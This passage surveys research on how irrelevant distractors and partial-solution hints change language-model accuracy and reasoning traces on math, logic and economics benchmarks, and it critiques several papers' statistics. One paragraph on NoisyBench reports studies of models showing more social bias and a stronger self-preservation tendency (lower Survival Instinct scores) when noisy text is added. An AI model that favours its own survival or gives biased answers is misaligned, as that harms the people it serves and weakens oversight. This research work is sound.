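Distractors can also appear to help. For *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) collected 1,737 puzzles from practice papers for Indian government exams and inserted one irrelevant sentence into some of them. The score of the reasoning model QwQ 32B fell from 17.66 to 14.58 percent on seating arrangements and from 27.64 to 23.77 percent on puzzles about codes, but rose from 42.47 to 45.21 percent on puzzles about family relationships. The researchers suggest that the score rose because the extra sentence disrupted a fragile shortcut and forced the model to reason more carefully.

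Chance is a simpler explanation for the rise on family relationships. The percentages fit a set of 146 puzzles, so the rise amounts to four more correct answers, and the researchers ran the model at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts. Chance could also explain the small falls on the other two types. Halder and colleagues report no result with distractors for sequential reasoning, which makes up 60 percent of the benchmark.

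### Sentences that fit any problem: CatAttack

The distractors described so far were written or filled in from templates to suit particular problems. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would cause errors when added to any math problem. In their method, CatAttack, they used one language model to propose additions and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, which is cheaper to run than a reasoning model. They then tested the successful additions on DeepSeek-R1 and settled on three: general advice about saving money, trivia about cats, and a question suggesting a number as the answer.

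On 225 problems, R1's error rate was 1.5 percent without any addition. It was 4.5 percent when the researchers counted a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to an error. Much of this threefold rise could come from the way they counted. The 4.5 percent should be compared with how often R1 would make at least one error in three attempts at the unaltered problem. If 1.5 percent is the error rate for a single attempt and the attempts are independent, that would be 4.4 percent (1 − 0.985³). The true figure would probably be lower, because errors tend to fall on the same hard problems.

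The saving advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, the suggested number doubled it, and the cat trivia left it unchanged. The abstract nevertheless claims that the cat trivia more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, and heise's news report *Cats irritate reasoning models* repeated this. Even for a smaller model trained on R1's responses, the trivia raised the error rate by only about a quarter. The suggested number is an answer hint, so only the saving advice and the trivia are distractors in the sense used here.

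### What reduces the effect

Researchers have tried changing the prompt, the question, the training and the way the model searches for a solution. The figures in this table come from different models and tests, so the gains are not directly comparable. The GSM-DC rows show step accuracy and the others show correct final answers.

| Remedy | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example that contains a distractor | code-davinci-002 | GSM-IC | 72.4% | 76.8% |
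| Instruction to ignore irrelevant information | code-davinci-002 | GSM-IC | 72.4% | 77.8% |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | code-davinci-002 | GSM-IC | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Rewriting the question first | Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM-IC, related topics | 51.7% | 61.3% |
| Training with many distractors instead of none | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM-DC, up to 15 steps | 35.9% | 78.0% |
| Training with many distractors instead of none | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM-DC, 16 to 22 steps | 13.2% | 18.6% |
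| Step-scored search after that training | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM-DC, 16 to 22 steps | 18.6% | 24.2% |
| Marking distractors in a graph | Gemma 3 12B | Bangla school problems | 54.3% | 64.0% |

Majority voting was the most effective change that Shi and colleagues tried. It raised accuracy on the base problems by only one point, so nearly all of the benefit was on problems with distractors. This suggests that the model could solve most of these problems but did not do so on every attempt.

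Worked examples helped on GSM-IC but not on GSM-NoOp. When Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In a second experiment, they instead gave eight solved versions of the test problem without the misleading clause. Most of the models they show still did not regain their lost accuracy, though a few weaker ones improved considerably. Examples may help more on GSM-IC because its distractors come from a limited set of templates, so a single example shows roughly what to ignore, whereas each clause in GSM-NoOp suggests a different wrong operation.

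Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had the model copy out only the relevant text and the question, then answer from that copy without seeing the original. In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then gets 10 more. The distractor is that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat used the 1,000 in an equation and answered 328. After rewriting the problem without Max, it correctly answered 25.

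Rewriting added about 10 points for distractors on related topics and 12 for randomly chosen ones. Telling this model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently help, although it had helped code-davinci-002. Rewriting takes extra computation and can delete something important. If the model dropped "60 meters each" from the James problem, it would turn a solvable problem into one with a missing condition.

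Training on distractors produced the largest gain in the table. Yang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 30,000 GSM-DC problems. Training with many distractors did not lower its step accuracy on problems without any, which was 82.3 percent, compared with 82.0 percent after training on clean problems. But a model trained with only a few distractors per problem reached 6.9 percent on solutions longer than 15 steps, worse than a model trained on clean problems. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so the model may have learned how GSM-DC is built more than how to judge relevance in general.

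The step-scored search uses a second model trained to score partial solutions. The first model proposes several next steps, the second scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. On the longest problems, the largest gain was 6.29 points, for a model trained on a medium number of distractors. On problems of the length seen in training, gains ranged from 0.5 to 4.3 points.

*DAGGER* has the model write the problem as a graph and label each quantity as relevant or as a distractor. A program then calculates the answer from the relevant quantities. The training data contained no deliberately added distractors, which makes it less likely that the model memorized their style. With this method, Gemma 3 12B still lost 12 to 14 points when distractors were added, compared with 22 to 24 points when it wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions.

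### Newer models

The effect has shrunk most on short grade-school problems, as Golsefid's results for o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash showed. Larger models do not always handle distractors better. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested Llama-2 models on problems with irrelevant numbers added. The larger models were better at separating relevant quantities from distractors on complex problems but had no consistent advantage on simple ones.

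On competition problems, the remaining effect looks modest. *Lost in the Noise* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.7 percent on the 2025 AIME without distractors and 81.3 to 83.3 percent with them, depending on the type of text added. The largest drop equals about two of the exam's 30 problems.

These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Comparing newer models directly on GSM-NoOp, which produced the largest falls in scores, would require the original questions, because a high score on a rebuilt version could mean either that models have improved or that the new clauses are easier to dismiss.

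## How distractors change the length and content of reasoning

The accuracy losses on GSM-IC, GSM-NoOp and GSM-DC don't show what the models wrote before reaching their wrong answers. A model that answers 585 for James's weekly total may have spent three paragraphs on whether his brother's distance counts, or it may have added the brother's 45 meters in a single line. Only the first kind of trace shows visible confusion, so the difference matters to anyone who reads traces for signs of error.

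### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise*, published in January 2026, introduced NoisyBench, which adds irrelevant text to questions from eleven existing test sets. They cover four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | What the model has to do | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Answer from supplied documents | SealQA, MultihopRAG, Musique |
| Reasoning | Solve math, science and logic problems | AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, BBEH-Mini |
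| Alignment | Choose answers that may reveal social bias or a wish to survive | BBQ, Self-Awareness, Survival Instinct |
| Tool use | Handle retail and airline requests with software tools | Two parts of TauBench |

Each question appeared once without a distractor and once with each of three kinds: random documents, random chat history from other users, and lookalike passages, which seem relevant but don't help. The researchers call lookalike passages hard negatives. The retrieval sets already had some, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. The distractors came before the question, and most were longer than 12,000 tokens.

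A language model checked whether each lookalike passage left the question intact, and then whether it contained or implied the answer. Removing the 2.7 percent that failed left 2,766 questions. A similar check of the random material found no overlap with the questions. No human reviewed the passages, so a distractor that changes the correct answer, like Betty's extra $2, could have remained in the set.

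The table shows each model's average score.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Lookalike passage | Loss with lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 41% |
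| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 81% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80 percent, comes from the last row and depends heavily on the use of harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on the retail tasks, and that one score accounts for most of the drop. An ordinary average of the eleven scores still shows large losses, about 45 percent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 29 percent, instead of 38, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

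The paper also reports that random text with no harmful intent is enough to make models misaligned, but its main examples come from tests with lookalike passages. In those tests, BBQ scores fell from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for R1. With random documents, the two models scored 90 and 87. Random chat history did lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's Survival Instinct score, from 84.4 to 53.7.

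Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised their scores on clean questions but lowered them on noisy ones. The researchers suggest that when a model takes a mistaken idea from a distractor, it carries that idea from one planning step to the next.

### Similar distractors and longer traces

The researchers measured how similar in meaning each distractor was to its question and sorted the pairs into five bands. Accuracy fell and the number of reasoning tokens rose from the least similar band to the most similar. Distractor length had only a weak, slightly negative correlation with output length. The researchers conclude that the model wrongly treats similar passages as useful and uses tokens to check them.

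Another test mixed different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant. The mixtures did more damage than any single kind, which also suggests that content matters more than length.

The five similarity bands pool all three kinds of distractor, which weakens the similarity result. The most similar band probably consists mainly of lookalike passages, many of which Gemini wrote to make the problem harder. These passages therefore differ from a stranger's chat history in more than similarity.

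Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, made a cleaner comparison by changing the similarity of the distractors while keeping their number fixed. In their math task, a similar distractor was another word problem on the same topic that needed a different operation. In their analogy task, it was a set of examples with the same relation between words but a different hidden rule. Similar distractors lowered accuracy in both tasks, especially the analogy task. They did not lower it in a third task, which asked the model to follow a chain of changes from one thing to another, because the names in the question identified the right chain. Similarity therefore seems to lower accuracy mainly when the distractor suggests a different method. The study tested five open models with at most 14 billion parameters and measured accuracy but not trace length.

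### Rewarding a model for finding the useful passage

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not directly train a model to separate useful text from noise. *Lost in the Noise* adds a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). Some training prompts contain both a useful background passage and a distractor. The model earns the extra reward if a judge model finds that it has copied or paraphrased the useful passage between two markers in its response.

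The table shows average scores on questions with lookalike passages.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer reward plus RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

For the two smaller models, the ordinary answer reward produced most of the gain. The largest improvement credited to RARE is probably a calculation error. The paper reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, up from 38.1 with the answer reward alone, but the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6. With that correction, adding RARE raised the average by 0.2 to 6.5 points over the answer reward alone, depending on the model and the distractor.

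The share of traces that followed a distractor also fell during RARE training. That is encouraging, though a model can quote the right passage without basing its answer on it. Prompt instructions had mixed effects, and fine-tuning on written examples lowered the average in eight of nine comparisons.

### Two ways to get a longer trace

*Lost in the Noise* also reports that accuracy declines as models use more reasoning tokens on noisy questions. The idea comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025), in which Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse.

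In the two simplest tasks, each with 2,500 questions, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The distractors are mathematical statements, such as invented probabilities, in one task and snippets of Python code in the other. A third task asks the model to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, some of which have little to do with grades. The fourth uses 200 logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid from clues. All but the largest puzzles include distracting clues.

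The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they told the model how much to reason, with a token budget for most models and a low, medium or high setting for OpenAI's. In the second, they set no budget, collected five responses to each question, and sorted them from shortest to longest. The table shows how many of the nine models clearly got worse or better with longer reasoning.

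| Task | Budget set: worse | Budget set: better | Sorted by length: worse | Sorted by length: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with math distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, with code distractors | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicting grades, without examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

With a set budget, only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse at counting. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent with math distractors, and to about 80 percent with code distractors. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 stayed near 100 percent with math distractors at every setting, and all three OpenAI models improved with code distractors.

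DeepSeek-R1 had the steepest decline in accuracy, but only when the researchers sorted its responses by length. With five math distractors, its accuracy was about 70 percent for the shortest responses and 30 percent for the longest.

### Whether the length causes the errors

Sorting responses to the same question rules out the explanation that hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, but an early mistake could also cause both. Suppose a model misreads a clue early in a logic puzzle, runs into a contradiction, goes back, tries other arrangements, and then guesses. The trace is long because of the misreading, and stopping the model earlier would not have produced the right answer.

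The logic puzzles fit this explanation well. All nine models did worse in their longer responses, yet none clearly did worse when given a larger budget, and four did better. (The main text reports that R1's accuracy falls with larger budgets, but the summary table shows no clear trend.) The researchers read the traces and found that the models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest ones, but often tested many possibilities and kept doubting earlier deductions in the longest.

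Setting the budget is a better test of cause and effect, because the researcher chooses it before the model starts. By that test, more reasoning made the Claude models worse at counting. However, the prompt included an unusual instruction, in capital letters, that the models must use all of their thinking tokens, and a question with the answer 2 leaves little to write about except the distractors. When a gentler prompt said they didn't need to use the whole budget, the Claude models still got worse with math distractors, so the pressure to keep writing doesn't fully explain the decline.

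The effect also depends on the task. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on GSM8K or GSM-IC, where accuracy stayed high with long reasoning.

*Lost in the Noise* only sorts responses by length and doesn't vary the reasoning budget. With lookalike passages as distractors, longer responses were less accurate for every model and test set examined. Without distractors, the pattern was mixed, and longer responses were more accurate on Musique and the retail tasks. Distractors therefore changed the relation between length and accuracy. But the experiment can't show that a smaller budget would have helped, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that more computation leads to worse performance.

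Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared the two methods on questions without added distractors. They collected at least 30 responses to each GPQA question and split them at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent, meaning the model was more likely to give different wrong answers than to repeat one. Larger budgets instead made errors somewhat more consistent. A trace that is long for its question may thus be a sign that the model is unsure, even where extra reasoning would help.

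Very short traces can also be less accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a question's correct traces, and fell as traces got shorter or longer than that. This held only for questions that the model solved some of the time.

*DAGGER* compares models on Bangla math problems with distractors and reports that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of all those tested, though it used many tokens. Long reasoning can help a model overall even if its longest traces are its worst.

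### What a wrong turn leaves behind

The content of a long trace could still do harm. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested this by editing traces. They first had ten reasoning models answer math and science questions 16 times each. For most models, shorter traces for the same question were more often correct. The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted correctness better than length did, and this relationship held for all ten models.

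They then took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off after an abandoned line of reasoning, and let the model continue from there. For comparison, they deleted the abandoned part and let the model continue without it.

| Model | Which abandoned part | Correct with it left in | Correct with it deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% |
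| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% |

Leaving abandoned steps in the text lowered the model's chances of answering correctly by 8 to 14 percentage points. Removing them would probably help less in ordinary traces, because Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had failed, where the abandoned steps were more likely to have done damage.

These questions had no added distractors, but the result suggests how a distractor could hurt a model that has already dismissed it. Gema and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the counting questions. The models were distracted by the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and answered wrongly. They also tended to try to use every piece of information in the prompt.

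In the grades task, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress when it had a larger reasoning budget. Study time has the strongest correlation with the real grades (0.73), while sleep and stress sound plausible but predict little. When the prompt included solved examples, the predictions still depended mainly on study time at every budget.

Distractors can even help, as in one variant whose questions imitate famous puzzles but ask something trivial. For example, one question gives the odds that two people in a room have the same birthday, then asks only how many rooms there are. Some models recognized the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. With a set reasoning budget, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues attribute this to the extra text making the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

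### The economics exam

The exam in *Wrong and More Confident*, published in August 2026, included a direct check of the written reasoning. It has 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Each problem appears with and without a red herring (an irrelevant passage with a median length of 37 words). The prompt either asks for a complete explanation or doesn't, so each problem has four versions. Each of 38 models answered every version five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

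When the prompt asked for an explanation, the judge model, Grok 4.3, assessed four things. It had the verified answer and the worked solution, which the tested models were not given.

| Share of responses | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Written reasoning matches the worked solution | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Final answer follows from the written reasoning | 0.859 | 0.846 |
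| Contains an explanation | 0.932 | 0.924 |

The red herring lowered the share of sound reasoning by 12 points but barely changed the form of the responses. The small differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. A typical failure was a complete derivation that led logically to a wrong answer.

The first two marks are not fully independent, because a judge that can see a wrong final answer may be more likely to mark the reasoning wrong too. The fall in correct answers doesn't depend on how the reasoning was marked, and it was larger, at 21 points, among answers that a fixed rule could grade. A second judge model agreed with the first on 97.6 percent of a sample of 2,750 responses. The marks apply to the explanation in the response, which may differ from the hidden trace that a reasoning model produces first.

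Among the 17 models that reason by default, adding a red herring changed the number of reasoning tokens by about 1 percent, well within the margin of error. Across all 38 models, responses arrived about 12 percent sooner with the red herring. In a separate test, the models rated problems with a red herring as slightly easier than those without one, by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, though that difference could be due to chance.

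This contrasts with the longer traces in NoisyBench. One reason may be that a few dozen words woven into an economics problem give a model much less to sift through than thousands of tokens of separate text. The added words may also be easier to mistake for a real part of the problem, which would give the model no reason to write more about them.

### Judging a trace by how it reads

These marks give a rough estimate of how far a reader can trust a coherent explanation, meaning one whose conclusion follows from its steps. With the red herring, 84.6 percent of responses were coherent but only 49.1 percent were correct, so at least 35.5 percent were coherent and wrong. That is about 70 percent of the wrong answers. A reader who accepted every coherent response would have been right at most 58 percent of the time, compared with at most 72 percent on the clean problems. The exam is hard, and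 the figures would be better on easier questions.

Coherence is a weak test because a distractor usually causes an error before the calculation starts. In "James runs 540 meters and his brother runs 45, so the total is 585", the arithmetic is correct and the conclusion follows from the steps, but the brother's distance should not have been included. To catch this mistake, a reader has to check the question to see whether each fact in the trace belongs in the answer.

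Other surface signs are of limited use. Length was not a warning sign in the economics exam, and a trace can also be long because the model had a large budget, which improved its answer. Mentions of the distractor are more informative but still ambiguous. In tests with pictures, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained for reasoning generally mentioned distractors more often than the models they were built from, and that the difference was consistent in wrong answers. But a model can also mention a distractor to correctly dismiss it, as in "the brother is irrelevant."

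In the economics exam, the red herring made the answers of models that reason by default slightly less consistent across the five attempts, a drop of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Five matching answers are therefore little reassurance. Solving the problem independently, or running it again without the suspicious passage, is a stronger check.

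## Hints that supply part of the solution

A model should ignore a distractor but use a solution hint. Researchers can make several kinds of hint from a worked solution with the final answer removed. For the James problem, such a solution might read: "James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, which makes 9 sprints. Each is 60 meters. Multiply 9 by 60."

| Kind of hint | Example |
|---|---|
| Opening of the solution | "James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, which makes" |
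| Solution with half the words hidden | "James □ 3 □ 3 times □ □, which □ 9 □. Each □ 60 □. □ 9 by □." |
| Answer to a sub-question | "James runs 9 sprints a week." |
| Method | "Multiply the number of sprints by their length." |

None of these states the total, unlike an answer hint such as the coach's 360.

If accuracy rises, the hint may have supplied an idea the model lacked, shortened the work so there were fewer steps to get wrong, or narrowed the possible answers. For example, an AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, but a hint that the answer is a multiple of 45 leaves only 23. A rise from 40 to 60 percent could have any of these causes, so telling them apart requires further comparisons, such as letting the model write for longer without a hint or giving it a hint from a different problem.

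### From no hint to a whole solution

The most detailed measurements come from *Hinted Scaling Laws* by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), who wanted to predict how well a large model would do on a test by measuring smaller, cheaper ones. On hard tests the small models all score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend, but hints raise their scores enough to measure.

The hint level, H, is 0 when the model gets no help. The researchers raised it in three ways:

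- **Truncation** puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. H is the share of the solution shown.
- **Masking** puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides randomly chosen words. H is the share of words left visible.
- **Logit mixing** adds no text to the tested model's prompt. A stronger "teacher" model, which can see the solution, influences each token that the tested model writes.

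Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token. Logit mixing adds the two models' scores together before choosing a token:

mixed score = tested model's score + H × teacher's score

As H grows, the teacher's preferences dominate.

The researchers removed the answer from each solution so that a model couldn't copy it. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, leading models wrote ten correct solutions to each problem. Another model then rewrote each solution to stop before the final step and never state the answer. A text search still found the answer in 19 of 600 AIME solutions and 158 of 1,760 HLE solutions. Nearly all of these matches were coincidences, such as a quantity from the problem that equals the answer, and only six solutions revealed the answer.

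Van Adrichem and colleagues treated GSM8K more loosely. They took the solutions that come with the problems and deleted the final answer line. For truncation they also blanked out the answer wherever else it appeared, but they don't mention doing this for masking. GSM8K solutions usually calculate the answer just before the final line, so a masked solution may still have shown it. H would then partly measure the chance that the answer was visible.

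Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level for every model. With masking, it rose steadily across the whole range, while truncation made little difference until the model could see most of the solution. The James example suggests one reason for this difference. The first ten of its twenty words repeat the question and stop just before the 9, whereas hiding ten words at random can leave both the 9 and the 60 visible. The difference also appeared on HLE, where the rewriting had removed the answers, so leaked answers can't fully explain it.

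Some models were too weak to use the hints. The Delphi models differ mainly in training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Those trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved at most 12 percent of the GSM8K problems under truncation, even when given the entire solution except the answer.

### Trading hints for model size

Van Adrichem and colleagues then described all the scores of a model family with one formula:

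accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Model scale: the base-10 logarithm of training FLOPs or of the number of parameters |
| H | Hint level |
| F | Floor below which the predicted accuracy never falls |
| L | Lower end of the S-curve |
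| A | Upper end of the S-curve, which can be below 100 percent |
| β₁ | How strongly scale moves a model along the curve |
| β₂ | How strongly hints move it along the curve |
| β₃ | A constant that sets where the rise begins |

The formula adds the effects of scale and hints, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Raising the hint level H by some amount has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁ times that amount. For example, if β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as raising C by 1, which means using ten times as much training compute.

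The measured scores roughly follow this pattern. Without hints, the Delphi models stayed near the floor on GSM8K up to about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7 percent, and the smallest of these used about a thousandth of 10²² FLOPs. The formula's predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average for both masking and truncation. It fits less well near the floor, where the exchange rate between hints and scale is not constant.

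The researchers fitted the formula to logit-mixing results from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, then used it to predict the GSM8K score, without hints, of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9 percent, while a standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

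A small model that matches a larger one with the help of a hint has not gained the larger model's ability. Logit mixing gives hints by combining a teacher model's token scores with those of the tested model. At moderate and high hint levels, ignoring the tested model's scores altogether raised accuracy on GSM8K, so the accuracy came from the teacher. On AIME, smaller Qwen2.5 models sometimes beat larger ones at the same hint level because their scores favored particular tokens less strongly, so the teacher's scores determined the output more often.

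A hint is informative about ability only if the model has to use it to solve the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a deliberately useless kind of help, which replaces the model's response with the correct answer in a fraction H of cases. At H = 0.5, a model that can solve nothing scores 50 percent, and one that solves a fifth of the problems scores 60 percent. All models that score zero without help get the same score with it, however close they were to a solution. Forecasts based on these scores were very poor.

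### Answers to earlier questions

Exam problems often come in parts that build on each other, so solutions to the earlier parts can serve as hints for the later ones. In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) collected 151 such problems in a set called HiMath. Each problem defines a new mathematical concept and then asks three questions about it. They tested models on the last question, usually a proof, and supplied correct solutions to the first two as hints.

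Supplying the solution to the middle question raised the eight models' scores by an average of 8.0 points, compared with 5.5 for the solution to the opening question. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to logical distance, since the final question builds directly on the middle one. The 2.5-point difference equals about four problems per model. At least one model gained more from the opening hint, since the smallest gain by any model was 2.8 points with that hint and 0.7 with the middle one.

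All eight models did better with a stronger model's imperfect solutions to both earlier questions than with a correct solution to either one alone. Correct solutions to both helped most. Even then, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only about 30 percent, up from about 21, so most of the difficulty lay in the final question itself. Because these hints were full solutions, they may have shown the model how to work with the new concept as well as giving it a result.

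Testing models with hints from other problems would show whether a hint has to be relevant or whether any added mathematics helps. Tu and colleagues ran this control only in a training experiment, in which models practiced with hints and then took the test without them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.8 percent after practice with relevant hints, 21.7 percent after practice with hints from other problems, and 19.6 percent after practice with no hints. Relevance clearly mattered in that experiment, but we can't infer from it how much of the 5.5- and 8.0-point gains came from relevant content, because the models with those gains saw the hints during the test.

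### More of a trace does not always help

A reasoning model's trace can also serve as a hint for another model. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, a different group from the one that studied missing premises, wanted to train reasoning models to write less. To find out how much of a trace is needed, they gave the opening of a reasoning model's trace to an ordinary model, one piece at a time. They started a new piece, or episode, wherever the trace had a phrase such as "let me verify". The Minimum Effective Hint is the shortest opening that works:

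K* = the smallest k for which M(x, e₁ … eₖ) = y

M is the ordinary model, x is the problem, e₁ … eₖ are the first k episodes, and y is the correct answer. A K* of 0 means the model needs no hint.

Between 36 and 50 percent of the problems needed no hint. Where a hint did help, the first 25 episodes were enough in 90 percent of cases. But for 68 to 75 percent of the problems, the model succeeded with one hint but failed with a longer one. The researchers conclude that a few pivotal steps matter more than the hint's length and that additional episodes can act as distractors. This would fit Feng and colleagues' finding that leaving abandoned steps in a trace lowers accuracy.

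Chance could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a longer opening makes no difference, and a model has an 80 percent chance of success at each of ten lengths. With one try per length, it would fail at least once after an earlier success on about 86 percent of problems. Luck also affects K*, because each additional length gives the model another chance to succeed. Such ups and downs can occur alongside the smooth curves in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, which average over many problems and repeated attempts.

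Part of the benefit may also come from openings that contain the answer as well as the pivotal idea. Reasoning models often reach an answer early and spend later episodes checking it, so an opening of 25 episodes could include the answer, and the method as described has no step to remove it.

### Putting a stalled trace back on course

In *HintMR*, Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave small models one hint at a time. The model wrote a step, received a hint about the next one, and continued. GPT-5.2 wrote the hints, usually with access to a full solution, and was told not to reveal the answer or later steps. The researchers then checked the hints. They also trained a small model to write hints for unfamiliar problems without seeing a solution.

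In one example, without hints, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed to solve a problem about a game and repeatedly wrote phrases like "getting stuck here". With seven hints from GPT-5.2, it gradually found the pattern in the game's states and solved the problem. It also succeeded with seven hints from the trained small model, although the first hint was poor.

The table shows the percentage of problems that the same model solved, by the source of the hints.

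| Problems | No hints | GPT-5.2 | Trained small model | Untrained small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (75) | 44.0 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 42.7 |
| MATH-500 sample (74) | 64.9 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 68.9 |
| AIME 2024 (29) | 20.7 | 69.0 | 34.5 | 27.6 |
| AIME 2025 (15) | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 6.7 |

The quality of the hints mattered. Hints from the untrained model lowered the NuminaMath score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7 to 36.0 percent, so working in steps with a partner is not enough by itself. A majority vote over eight attempts used far more tokens than the hints but left the AIME 2024 score at 20.7 percent.

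Much of the 48-point gain on AIME 2024 probably came from hints making up for very short traces, and less of it from hints supplying ideas the model lacked. Without hints, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote an average of only 929 tokens per problem in this study. In *Hint Tuning*, the same model wrote about 13,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem and solved 53.8 percent without help. It also solved 92.6 percent of the full MATH-500 set, a higher share than it solved with the best hints on a sample in this study. Hossain and colleagues ran the models in a compressed form where possible, which may account for part of the difference.

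Having the correct answer is not enough for a model to write a good hint. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026), small models were given their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, wrote themselves a hint that did not state the answer, and tried again. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points, and gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer. Some of this rise may be luck, since the models retried only questions they had got wrong.

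### The Tower of Hanoi algorithm

Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that giving a model a complete method can fail to help at all. They used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never rest on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks.

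Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks. The researchers then added the standard algorithm to the prompt: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its target, and move the others on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. The models still failed at roughly the same number of disks. The researchers had expected following given steps to take much less computation than finding a solution, and concluded that reasoning models have trouble carrying out exact steps.

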